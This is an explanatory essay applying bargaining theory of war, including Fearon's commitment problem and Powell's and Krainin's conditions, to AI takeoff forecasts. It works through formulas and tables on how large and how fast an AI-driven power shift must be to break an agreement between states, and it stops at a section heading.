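# Do AI takeoff models imply power shifts large enough to break bargains between states?

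## The question and the ideas behind it

Bargaining theory, a branch of political science, treats war as the breakdown of a negotiation. One of its central findings is that two rivals can lose an agreement that suits them both if one is about to become much stronger than the other. Economists and AI forecasters use takeoff models to estimate how fast AI capability and economic output could grow once machines do most of the thinking that people now do for pay. If that growth is fast enough and one state gets it before its rival, power could shift enough to break such an agreement.

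Two states might agree to limit their development of AI on terms that are fair today, meaning that each does at least as well under them as it could by force. But if the limits still allow progress, both governments may expect one state to pull well ahead within a few years. The state that expects to fall behind, the *declining state*, has to consider what terms the *rising state* will demand once it is ahead. If those terms look bad enough, the declining state may prefer to use force now, while it could still win a decent share. The question is how large the expected shift in power must be before a fair deal stops being worth keeping, and whether takeoff forecasts imply a shift that large.

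### The bargaining model of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments that reason soundly about their own interests ever fight. This is puzzling because both sides know beforehand that war is destructive. Whatever division of land or influence a war ends in, the two governments could have agreed to it at the outset and kept what the fighting destroyed.

In his example, two parties can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can choose to fight instead, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, minus $20), and neither should accept less than that in a negotiation. But any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. The *bargaining surplus* is the amount to be divided minus what the two sides could expect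 to get by fighting, which here is $100 minus $60, or $40.

Two quantities describe the example. The *win probability*, p, is the chance that the rising state would win a fight now, and the *cost of fighting*, d, is the fraction of everything at stake that a fight would destroy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, writes the value of fighting as p(1 − d) for one side and (1 − p)(1 − d) for the other. Fearon's numbers correspond to p = 0.5 and d = 0.4. If p rises to 0.8, fighting is worth $48 to the stronger side and $12 to the weaker one. The surplus is still $40, so many splits are still better than war for both sides, though the stronger side gets more. In this model, then, unequal power doesn't prevent peace as long as the balance of power doesn't change.

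The result assumes that there is some true chance of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stakes. A holy site or a throne seems hard to divide, but Fearon pointed out that states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell went further and argued that even an indivisible prize leaves bargains that both sides prefer to fighting, and the difficulty is getting the parties to abide by them.

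### Why bargaining fails anyway

Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a deal. One is private information. Suppose each party to the $100 dispute is certain that it would win. Each then values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Before the war of 1904, Japanese leaders knew far more than the Russians about how well Japan's army would fight. Saying so would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

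The other reason is the *commitment problem*: both sides would gain from an agreement, but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it later. This can happen even when neither side has secrets or changes its motives. An extension of Fearon's example shows how. A fresh $100 arrives every year, and a war settles who gets all of it from then on. Both sides know that p, the rising state's chance of winning, will go from 0.5 this year to 0.8 next year. Fighting destroys $10 of each year's $100, instead of $40. The declining state can expect $45 a year if it fights now. From next year the rising state could expect $72 a year by force, so it has no reason to honour any promise that leaves it with less, and the declining state can count on $28 at most. Even if the rising state handed over the entire $100 this year as compensation, that would not make up for losing $17 a year indefinitely, at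 least for a government that cares about the long run.

With Fearon's original costs, the same change in the odds would not break the bargain. The declining state could expect only $30 a year from fighting now but could still hope for as much as $52 after the shift. Whether a shift breaks a bargain depends on its size relative to what fighting destroys.

Analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this tradition to AI. Fearon argued that growth alone does not explain war, because the two sides could keep adjusting the terms between them as their relative power changed. Growth leads to war only if the rising state also cannot commit now to how it will act later. He also argued that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later and, contrary to a common view, need not expect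 an attack.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but no one could have enforced the promise once Russia was strong. Fearon did not think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

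Takeoff could aggravate both problems, but only the commitment problem depends on how much power shifts and how quickly. It is also harder to solve through inspections. Even if each government could see all of the other's data centres and models, and they agreed on who was ahead and who would be further ahead in two years, the commitment problem could remain.

### What counts as breaking a bargain

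Agreements can end without a war. The declining state can take *preventive action*, meaning it uses force or sabotage now because waiting would leave it weaker. The possibilities include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, and many could stay covert, according to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on the race to build AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks (AGI). The rising state can honour a deal while it is weak and break it once it is strong. Either state can also quit an agreement on AI restraint and begin to race.

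Powell's version of the theory is general enough to represent each of these. In it, either side can use force to lock in an expected share of the benefits from then on, but doing so destroys part of what is at stake. "Force" has a broad meaning here. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same structure in coups, where a rich elite seizes power during a crisis because it does not trust the poor majority to keep taxes low afterwards. He also found it in party politics, where a party that expects to lose office may wrap its policies in wasteful procedures that its opponents cannot undo, because it doubts that they would otherwise leave the policies alone.

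A preventive strike fits this description directly. A broken promise fits through the rising state's payoffs. As that state's option to use force becomes more valuable, the least it will settle for rises, and the declining state can see this coming. Quitting a restraint agreement is more like the case of the party and its procedures. The state gives up the safety and savings that restraint offers in return for an expected share of whatever the race yields. Here p is the chance of winning the race, and d has to include the risk that a hurried race ends in disaster. The fit is loosest in this case because a lock-in is supposed to last, and a government that quits an agreement may resume negotiations a year later.

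Restraint can also fail without a large power shift. In one possible situation in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing while the other continues. The temptation to speed up and cut corners is strongest when the two are nearly even. A power shift below the threshold would therefore not guarantee that a pause will hold.

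### From takeoff to a shift in power

Powell doubted whether ordinary economic growth could set off this mechanism. In his 2004 article, he recalled his 1999 suggestion that differences in states' growth rates shift military power too little to explain war in this way. He added that plausible values for such simple models are very hard to determine. Takeoff forecasts reopen the question because they can involve far higher growth rates than those he considered.

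*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it and beyond. Writers disagree about how to measure it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Others argue more about how progress would unfold. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will improve continuously and visibly. Those who expect a rapid one think AI that can automate AI research could speed up its own development and make years of advances in months or weeks. If AGI arrived early, that would not settle the dispute, because later progress could still be gradual.

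Forecasters often track AI progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer doubles its stock of chips and finds a method that needs half the computation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. The measure puts hardware and software gains on one scale, which is useful because software can improve, and rivals can copy it, without new factories.

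A growth forecast alone cannot show whether a bargain between states will break. If two states grow at the same rate from the same starting point, their relative power does not change, however fast they grow. The forecast must first be converted into a capability gap, which depends on how long the follower takes to match the leader's current capability. A follower six months behind trails by a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. The next step is to estimate how much that gap changes each state's probability of winning. Only that change can be compared with the threshold for breaking a bargain, which in Powell's general condition is the point where the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus.

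The step from capability gap to win probability is the most open to challenge, and Fearon is among those who dispute it. In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even massive AI-driven growth would give a state no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary, at least in the classical sense of being able to take territory. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its enemies, but its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion. In Fearon's account, a serious crisis between nuclear powers resembles an auction in which each side bids with the risk it will run, and the side with more at stake may outbid the richer one. If he is right, a capability gap of 64 to 1 might barely change the win probability, p. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology.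 A government that expects its rival to gain a disarming first strike has the same reason to act early whether or not it is right.

### The argument as it stands

Writers on AI and war have mostly described the connection in words rather than calculating it. Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* starts from the observation that many commitments between states hold because a state that breaks its word can expect to be punished later. An actor that got far enough ahead during a takeoff might put itself beyond punishment. Its rivals, foreseeing this, could conclude that they had no better option than war before that point. Cotton-Barratt calls this fundamental instability, a situation in which no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone has an interest in maintaining. The essay separates it from a failure to navigate, where good arrangements do exist but leaders misread their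 position, hold out for too much or run out of time to build trust. Only fundamental instability is a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. Cotton-Barratt thinks failures to navigate are probably easier to reduce, but a calculation about power shifts cannot detect them.

Delaney (2025), in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two explanations. The first concerns information. Satellites can show roughly how much computing power a rival has, but not which algorithms it runs, and this problem will get worse as developers keep their best models in-house. Delaney puts more weight on the second, commitment. A state that alone develops artificial superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rest of the world can no longer constrain it, and it could then ignore any treaty it had signed beforehand. Rivals could accept the superintelligence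 itself if its owner could guarantee to share the gains and leave them alone, since they would have every reason to prefer that to risking a nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether such a guarantee is possible.

Delaney judges it more likely than not that a lone developer of superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. One reader put the probability below 10%, arguing that nuclear retaliation is very hard to rule out, that drone swarms have potential defences, and that outdoing the best human hackers seems very hard. Another expected superintelligence to look from outside like a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread slowly, more like the arrival of computers than of nuclear weapons. These objections concern the size of the shift and whether a rival would notice it in time to act, and they don't challenge the logic of the commitment problem. A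 verbal argument cannot settle how large or how noticeable the shift would have to be to break a bargain.

Some related work is more formal. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI as a series of games and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. A separate mathematical model from RAND, an American research organisation, is meant to let policymakers compare strategies for the same race. Judging whether a forecast takeoff would break a particular bargain requires a calculation that uses both the forecast and the conditions under which the bargain holds. The calculation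 below is an illustration that combines published forecasts with published bargaining conditions.

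## How large a power shift a bargain can survive

The condition used in the calculation comes from Powell's 2004 article, and Powell's 2006 article reduces it to a simple rule about the losses from fighting. In both, two states share a benefit that arrives every year. They can divide this year's benefit immediately, but neither can commit to how it will divide next year's. Either state can also use force, which causes losses but gives the winner the entire future stream of benefits. The two articles model these losses differently. The derivation here follows the 2006 version, in which fighting destroys a fraction d of the stream.

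### What force secures and what a promise can match

The model adds up benefits that arrive in different years using a *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of one unit of benefit received a year from now. All the examples here use δ = 0.96, so $100 next year is worth $96 now, and $100 every year forever, starting today, is worth $2,500 ($100 divided by (1 − 0.96)).

In the earlier example, two states share $100 a year, fighting destroys a tenth of the stream, and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 this year to 0.8 next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of what survives, or $1,125. In general, it can expect $100 × (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ), where p is the rising state's current chance of winning, d is the share that fighting destroys, and δ is the discount factor.

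The rising state would like to match that sum and avoid the fight. It can hand over all of this year's $100 and promise a share of the future, but the promise is credible only if the state will have no reason to break it later. From next year it could expect $1,800 by force (0.8 × 0.9 × $2,500), so it will not settle for less and can credibly promise at most the remaining $700, which is worth $672 today because it is a year away. The best credible offer is therefore $772, which is $353 less than the declining state can expect from fighting.

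Peace would be possible if the rising state could pay $453 at once instead of $100. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares the limit on what it can pay to a "liquidity constraint", because the rising state will have plenty of bargaining power next year but cannot use it now.

The same steps work for any numbers. Let each year's benefit be 1, let B be the value of the whole stream, and let M1 and M2 be what the rising and the declining state can secure by force. The declining state fights if

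M2(now) > 1 + δ[B − M1(next year)].

The whole stream is this year's benefit plus a discounted copy of itself (B = 1 + δB), so the right-hand side equals B − δM1(next year). Moving the M1 term to the left and subtracting M1(now) from both sides gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

δM1(next year) − M1(now) > B − [M1(now) + M2(now)].

The left side of the condition is the shift in power over one period, measured as the growth in what the rising state can secure by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus. In the example the shift is $603 and the surplus is $250, so the bargain fails. Powell also interprets the condition as two claims that total more than the stream being divided is worth. The declining state has a claim worth $1,125 now, and the rising state will have a claim next year worth $1,728 in today's money. The claims total $2,853, but the stream is worth $2,500.

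A shift does not have to be certain to break a bargain. The 2004 version uses the expected growth in the rising state's position, so a 30 percent chance of a 50-point rise in p has the same effect as a certain rise of 15 points. A rival may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, and may also doubt that the leader is on course to get one, as *Demonstrating Restraint* points out. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the leader will get it. A technology that would raise p from 0.5 to 1 then counts as an expected rise of 12.5 points.

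### The rule for patient states

Suppose that p rises once, by an amount Δ, and then stays where it is. Putting the formulas for fighting into the condition and cancelling the common factor leaves

[δ(p + Δ) − p](1 − d) > d.

If the states are very patient, δ is close to 1 and the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, or

Δ > d/(1 − d).

The declining state fights when its gain from fighting now rather than later exceeds what the fight destroys. The table shows how much p must rise for this to happen, first for very patient states and then for states that start equally strong and have an annual discount factor of 0.96.

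| Cost of fighting (d) | Threshold for very patient states | Threshold with δ = 0.96 and p0 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 5 points | about 8 points |
| 0.10 | 11 points | 14 points |
| 0.20 | 25 points | 28 points |
| 0.33 | 50 points | 54 points (impossible from an even start) |

Patience makes war more likely here because the rising state can immediately hand over only this year's benefit, and a more patient government values that benefit less relative to future ones. In the $100 example, the condition for war holds at any discount factor above about 0.76.

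Powell found the same threshold for first-strike advantages. Choosing to negotiate shifts power because it gives a state's rival the chance to strike first. If striking first adds f to a state's chance of winning and being struck first subtracts f, the bargain fails for patient states when 2f exceeds d/(1 − d). At a cost of d = 0.05, an edge of 3 percentage points either way would be enough. Leaders might act on such an edge even if it were imaginary, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

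The rule sets a high threshold for war by assuming that, in later years, the declining state gets the whole surplus and the rising state accepts the bare minimum that keeps it from fighting. In a simpler model from Powell's later chapter, the rising state makes all the offers and keeps the surplus. The declining state can then expect only what it could get by fighting later, so a much smaller shift is enough to make it fight now. With the costs and discounting in the table's third row, this lowers the threshold from 28 points to just over 3. A shift above d/(1 − d) therefore breaks the bargain between patient states however they negotiate. Below that level, peace may depend on who sets the later terms, and private information or the temptation to race can still break an agreement.

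### The ceiling on costs

Since p cannot exceed 1, it can rise by at most 1 − p0. No shift can therefore satisfy the patient-state rule once d, the share of the stake that force destroys, reaches (1 − p0)/(2 − p0). This limit is a third of the stake if the two sides start level. It is 0.44 if the declining state would still win four fights out of five (p0 = 0.2), and 0.17 if it would win only one in five (p0 = 0.8). No shift is large enough once force destroys half the stake, whatever the starting balance.

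This applies even when the rising state becomes certain to win, because it would still lose d by fighting and so would do better to leave its opponent an amount smaller than d. Suppose fighting destroys 0.4 of the stake. The declining state expects 0.3 from an even fight now, but could get up to 0.4 later from a rival that wants to avoid the damage.

The ceiling holds only if force is as destructive after the shift as before. A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI might be able to win with little destruction as well as with certainty. Powell's general condition covers this case because it depends only on what each state could secure at each date. Suppose force would destroy 0.4 of the stake today but only 0.1 after the shift, when the rising state is certain to win. The declining state can expect 0.3 by fighting now but at most 0.1 by waiting, so the bargain fails even though the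 share destroyed by fighting today is above the ceiling. The destructiveness of war today protects a bargain only if war will also be highly destructive for the rising state later.

### Choosing a value for the cost of force

Setting a value for d requires defining what is at stake as well as estimating the damage. If a war wipes out one year's benefits and leaves later years untouched, it destroys 4 percent of the discounted value of all future benefits at a discount factor of 0.96. If it reduces every year's benefits by a fifth, it destroys 20 percent. This choice can determine whether a small shift in power is enough to cause war. In an earlier model by Fearon, states bargain over territory that itself confers military power, and war has a one-time cost. For very patient states, that cost is negligible next to the endless stream of benefits, so any sudden jump in power can lead to war,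 however small. When Powell made war destroy a fraction d of the whole stream, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) could lead to war.

Keeping the peace can also be expensive. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war, but it also affects estimates of d. If an arms race uses up 3 percent of the stake and victory would end the race, the surplus from avoiding a war that destroys 10 percent is only 7 percent.

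The figures for particular kinds of force are illustrative assumptions. An AI project is a small part of everything two great powers have at stake, so contained sabotage might destroy 1 percent or less. The figure of 0.05 for sabotage leaves some room for retaliation and escalation. For a limited war, 0.2 represents lasting losses of trade, military forces and growth equal to five full years of benefits, though the figure could be much lower if the fighting was brief and trade recovered. A nuclear war between major powers would probably destroy well over half of the stake, which is above the ceiling for any starting balance.

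The fractional form of the model may understate the cost of nuclear war. It gives the loser nothing, but a nuclear war could leave a government worse off than if it had surrendered everything peacefully. The version in Powell's 2004 article allows for this by subtracting a separate cost from each state's expected share, which can take the result below zero. For patient states, the rise in p in a single period must then exceed the sum of the two costs to break the bargain. If each state would lose the equivalent of 60 percent of the stake, p would have to rise by 120 percentage points, which is impossible.

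States might still take gambles that carry some risk of nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* predicts that a preventive war with a peer would be "extremely costly" for the United States even with good odds of winning, but warns that a government could accept the risk of nuclear escalation to remove a threat to its sovereignty. Such a threat makes the stake larger, so the same damage is a smaller fraction of it. Published assessments disagree about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

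### The case for cheap sabotage, and its critics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the best-known case that states already have easy ways to stop a rival. They propose *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a deterrence regime in which states respond to a rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. They stress that sabotage is relatively easy, though the responses they describe escalate as far as broader hostilities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are therefore likely anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn these threats into a working system of deterrence.

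The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stand-off, but retaliatory strikes are not the core threat in the AI version, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. Nuclear retaliation deters an attack by making it ruinous, which in Powell's terms means a very high d. The threat of preventive sabotage is believable because sabotage would do little harm to the state that carries it out, which means a low d. But a low d also makes bargains fragile. If force destroys only 5 percent of the stake, a state has reason enough to act when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by a little over 5 percentage points. The proposal's answer is that a state that foresees sabotage will not try to pull ahead, which assumes that states choose whether the shift happens.

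Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that sabotage would stay easy. They expect frontier projects to become much better protected, partly with the help of AI. If covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on the threat of open military attack. A government might then attack a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training its most advanced system there, and risk a nuclear response. The threat would also be credible only if leaders on each side already believed that the other found AI development beyond some point intolerable. They cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more dangerous, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, so they do not reject deterrence outright.

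A simple calculation shows how much this disagreement affects the threshold. Suppose sabotage destroys 1 percent of the stake if it stays contained and 80 percent if it leads to nuclear war. With a 5 percent chance of escalation, the expected cost is about 0.05 and the threshold for patient states is a shift of about 5 points. A 25 percent chance raises the cost to about 0.21 and the threshold to 26 points. These probabilities are invented, but the results suggest that the risk of escalation affects d far more than the value of the machines or software destroyed.

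A state also has less reason to attempt sabotage if it is likely to fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely had a very large effect, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also questions whether cyberattacks would be enough, and doubts that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over AI. In the model, sabotage that is likely to fail means a high p0, which leaves less room for p to rise but doesn't change the d/(1 − d) threshold. If an attack would fail four times out of five, the declining state has at most 20 percentage points left to lose. Greater resilience could therefore discourage preventive action without making it any more destructive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting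 Stability*. They think the United States could deter conflict by making its AI ecosystem more resilient.

### When force only buys time

In Powell's model, the use of force ends the game, with one side winning the whole future stream of benefits and the other eliminated. The formal model in *Demonstrating Restraint* also ends once preventive conflict occurs. Successful sabotage, however, might leave the rival with its researchers, its knowledge and most of its money. Even Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could not permanently halt progress, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving until passing today's frontier no longer required large data centres.

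If sabotage merely preserves the current balance for three years, the declining state gains only about 12 percent of what a permanent block would bring, because those years account for about 12 percent of the stake's present value at an annual discount factor of 0.96. The sabotage is therefore worthwhile only if it brings far smaller losses than the state would accept for a permanent block. A delay is worth more if the state can use it to catch up or negotiate. The state could also repeat the sabotage, but it would risk escalation again each time.

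A rival's temporary lead endangers a declining state more than temporary sabotage helps it, because the rising state could use force while it is ahead and make the result permanent. This is true even if the declining state may expect to catch up eventually. The d/(1 − d) rule works best when the choice is between final outcomes. It overstates what the declining state gains from sabotage that only delays a rival, so the true threshold is higher unless the delay changes who wins the race.

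### Whether shifts this large are plausible

As Powell suggested, differences in economic growth seem to shift military power too little to cause war through this mechanism. If growth raised a state's chance of winning by 7 percentage points in a single year, that would break a bargain between patient states only where force destroyed less than about 6.5 percent of the stake. Where a limited war would destroy 20 percent of the stake (d = 0.2), breaking the bargain would take a shift more than three times as large.

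The model uses the probability of winning a war, so data on wealth or weapons alone would not show whether a bargain could survive a shift in power. A state can become richer or better armed without changing who would win, and a modest gain can be decisive between closely matched forces. The one-step rule also does not account for small yearly shifts that can add up over time.

Powell also questioned whether shifts this large are realistic. In the 2006 article, he calls a jump of at least d/(1 − d) "substantively less plausible" than the small jumps that rivers and mountain ranges might produce when territory changes hands. In his later chapter, he says that the models in this literature are too general to seriously "calibrate", or fit with realistic numbers, and that the need for a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may look "substantively suspect". One reason is that a government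 that is falling behind can move money from consumption to arms and offset part of its decline, so a large economic shock need not cause a large shift in relative power.

The strongest statistical support Powell cites comes from American state politics, where parties entrench their policies before they lose control. Power can shift suddenly there because a few seats can decide who controls a legislature. Powell thought this evidence had limited relevance where institutions are weak, because no rule turns a bare majority into control. Power could also shift suddenly when a third party changes sides, and a study by Fearon and David Laitin gives some support for this. They examined 30 civil wars chosen at random from 139 and found that changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the war. Powell left open how much conflict is explained by shifts in power.

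## Shifts that take years, and stakes that grow

The one-step rule compares one period with the next, but the theory doesn't set the length of a period. The examples so far have used a year. Suppose instead that two governments can revise their deal every month, and that the rising state goes from an even chance of winning to certain victory over twelve months. That shift would be extraordinary, yet p would rise by only about 4 points a month. If fighting destroys a fifth of the stake, then under the one-step rule p must rise by about 25 points in a single period to break the bargain. If the governments could revise their deal daily, p would rise by only about a seventh of a point per period. By this test, no smooth takeoff could break a bargain, however fast, because one could always choose a shorter period.

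Some scholars come close to accepting that conclusion. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, write that a shift in power can cause preventive war only if it is large and so rapid that the two sides cannot negotiate before the advantage changes hands. If they can adjust their terms as power shifts, the rising state can extract a series of small concessions without fighting. On this view, AI progress could cause a preventive war only if it shifted power before states could negotiate at all.

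But the one-step rule overstates what the declining state can expect next month. It assumes that the rising state will then settle for no more than it could win by force at that moment. Yet by then the rising state will be only eleven months from certain victory, and if peace lasts it can wait. It will have no reason to accept terms that ignore what it could take at the end of the year, so the declining state cannot trust it to keep to such a settlement.

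### Comparing power now with power years later

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) analyses shifts that last any number of periods. The resulting condition is derived from the same elements as the one-step rule and compares the rising state's power now with its discounted power at a later date. Let the present value of the whole stake be 1 and T be the number of years until the later date.

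If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p0)(1 − d). If it keeps the peace for T years, the most it can receive in that time is everything that arrives, which is worth 1 − δ^T. The rest of the stake is worth δ^T today. At that point the rising state can secure a fraction pT(1 − d) of it by force, so the declining state can hope for at most δ^T[1 − pT(1 − d)]. Adding the two amounts gives the best that peace can offer, and the declining state fights if

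(1 − p0)(1 − d) > 1 − δ^T·pT(1 − d).

Dividing by 1 − d and rearranging gives

δ^T·pT − p0 > d/(1 − d).

For a shift that takes one year, this is the same as the one-step rule. For longer shifts, the length of a bargaining period no longer matters, because δ^T depends only on how much time passes. Twelve monthly discount factors multiply to the same 0.96 as one annual factor. In the example of a total shift over twelve months, the left side is 0.96 − 0.5, or 0.46, and the right side is 0.25, so the bargain fails whether the governments meet once a year or every day.

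Suppose the rising state's chance of winning, p, starts at one in three, the annual discount factor is 0.96 and fighting destroys a fifth of the stake. If the shift takes one year, p must rise by 82 percent, from 0.33 to 0.61, to break the bargain. Over two years, a rise of 38 percent a year is enough. Over twelve years, about 9 percent a year is enough, although p ends at 0.95. These are percentage increases in p itself, so 9 percent in the first year is a gain of only 3 percentage points.

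Krainin concludes that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, and that a shift can cause war after a delay. The first conclusion connects the bargaining model to power transition theory, an older school that traces major wars to long-term changes in national strength. To illustrate the second, suppose both sides expect p to stay at 0.5 for five years and then jump to 0.9 in the sixth, with fighting again destroying a fifth of the stake. At the outset the jump is too distant to satisfy the condition, since 0.96^6 × 0.9 − 0.5 is only 0.20. Two years later the same calculation gives 0.26, which is above the threshold of 0.25. The declining state can therefore accept peace for two years and attack in the third, before the balance has moved.

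A long calm before an expected takeoff would therefore be weak evidence that the bargain was safe. Uncertainty about who will lead could also produce such a calm. If two equal rivals are equally likely to end up dominant, neither expects its position to improve on average, which gives neither a reason to attack. That changes once it is clear which rival is pulling ahead.

### What speed changes

Discounting helps a bargain survive slow shifts, because the rising state can hand over the benefits of every year before it becomes strong. The table shows how many points p must rise from an even start to satisfy Krainin's condition, with an annual discount factor of 0.96.

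| Length of the shift | Fighting destroys 5% | Fighting destroys 10% | Fighting destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 points | 14 points | 28 points |
| 3 years | 12 points | 19 points | 35 points |
| 5 years | 18 points | 25 points | 42 points |
| 10 years | 33 points | 42 points | impossible |

If fighting destroys 20 percent of the stake, a shift that takes more than about seven years cannot meet the condition, even if it ends with the rising state certain to win. The limit is about twelve years if fighting destroys 10 percent, and between fourteen and fifteen years if it destroys 5 percent. Slower shifts give the rising state enough time to compensate its rival from what both states produce during the shift.

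Whether a takeoff lasts a month or a year matters far less to this condition than whether it lasts one year or ten. At the 20 percent cost, an overnight shift would need to be 25 points, compared with 28 for one that took a year. A very fast takeoff might still be more dangerous for other reasons, such as leaving leaders less time to correct mistakes.

The declining state has most reason to worry about the future date when δ^T·pT is largest, because the condition is most likely to hold then. With a constant stake and a discount factor of 0.96, a date one year later is more dangerous only if p grows by more than about 4 percent of its current value in that year. Once the rising state's odds have nearly levelled off, later dates are no more dangerous.

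### Who keeps what peace saves

Krainin's condition holds under any bargaining procedure because it already assumes the best possible outcome for the declining state, which gets everything before the shift and, afterwards, everything the rising state would not fight for. A declining state that can still make conquest destructive, for example with nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, may therefore be able to claim much of what conquest would destroy, even though it would lose a war.

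A weak state's ability to inflict damage helps it in bargaining only if its rival believes it would keep inflicting damage when it could surrender instead. In the model by Leventoğlu and Slantchev, war is a series of battles with chances to negotiate in between, and each side wants to settle as soon as possible. Neither can therefore credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack. An attacker can then expect a shorter, less damaging war, so deterrence can fail.

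At the other extreme is the model from Powell's later chapter, in which the rising state makes every offer and its rival can only accept or fight. The declining state compares fighting this year with taking all of this year's benefits and being able to fight next year from a weaker position. It fights now if

(1 − p0)(1 − d) > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p1)(1 − d),

where p1 is the rising state's chance of winning next year. This simplifies to

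δ·p1 − p0 > (1 − δ)·d/(1 − d).

The right side is now a twenty-fifth of what it was, because 1 − δ is 0.04, so the one-year threshold from an even start, at a cost of 20 percent, drops from 28 points to about 3. If the sides could expect to split the later surplus equally, the threshold would be about 16 points. Much of the uncertainty about a shift's effect therefore comes from uncertainty about how the two sides would bargain after it.

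Negotiating more often does not save the bargain here. If the states negotiate monthly, the bargain breaks if one state's chance of victory rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in a month, which is still about 3 points a year. Under the take-it-or-leave-it condition, a state that always grows more slowly than this can reach complete dominance without provoking an attack. Taken literally, though, the condition also means that a gain of a third of a point in a single month would cause a war. No government can measure its chance of victory that precisely, so the formula is better for showing whether a change makes war more or less likely than for predicting when an attack would come.

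The destructiveness of war gives a state very little protection under these terms. If fighting would destroy half the stake, the limit rises only to about 6 points a year. If power would shift completely within one year, the declining state gains from war unless fighting would destroy more than about 92 percent of the stake. A state that expects to be left with nothing has reason to fight for even a small chance at what remains, unless defeat would be worse than peaceful surrender, as it might be in a nuclear war.

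A state can reach a similar position by losing its means of making conquest destructive, even if the bargaining procedure is fair. Suppose war today would destroy a fifth of the stake, but conquest after the shift would destroy nothing. If the two states start evenly matched, a one-year shift of about 13 points is enough to break the bargain, instead of 28. A total shift could still break it if spread over more than twelve years, instead of seven.

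*Demonstrating Restraint* describes two speculative ways in which a leading state could preserve its rivals' position. It could place valuable assets with a third party that would seize or destroy them if the leading state attacked. The leading state would then have to overpower its victim and the third party at the same time, which in the model keeps the later cost of conquest high. It could also build active shields, which are weapons designed so that they cannot be used for a first strike. If these worked and rivals could verify them, they would mainly affect pT, by keeping the leading state from becoming certain to win an offensive war.

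States may be able to choose how fast power shifts. Powell (2013), in *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power*, asks when governments facing an armed opposition try to disarm it, how fast they do so, and when the attempt leads to fighting. A rising state that makes all the offers keeps the resources saved by avoiding war, so if it can control its own growth, it has a strong motive to grow slowly enough to keep the bargain intact, though a government racing a close competitor might not feel able to slow down.

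### When the stake itself grows

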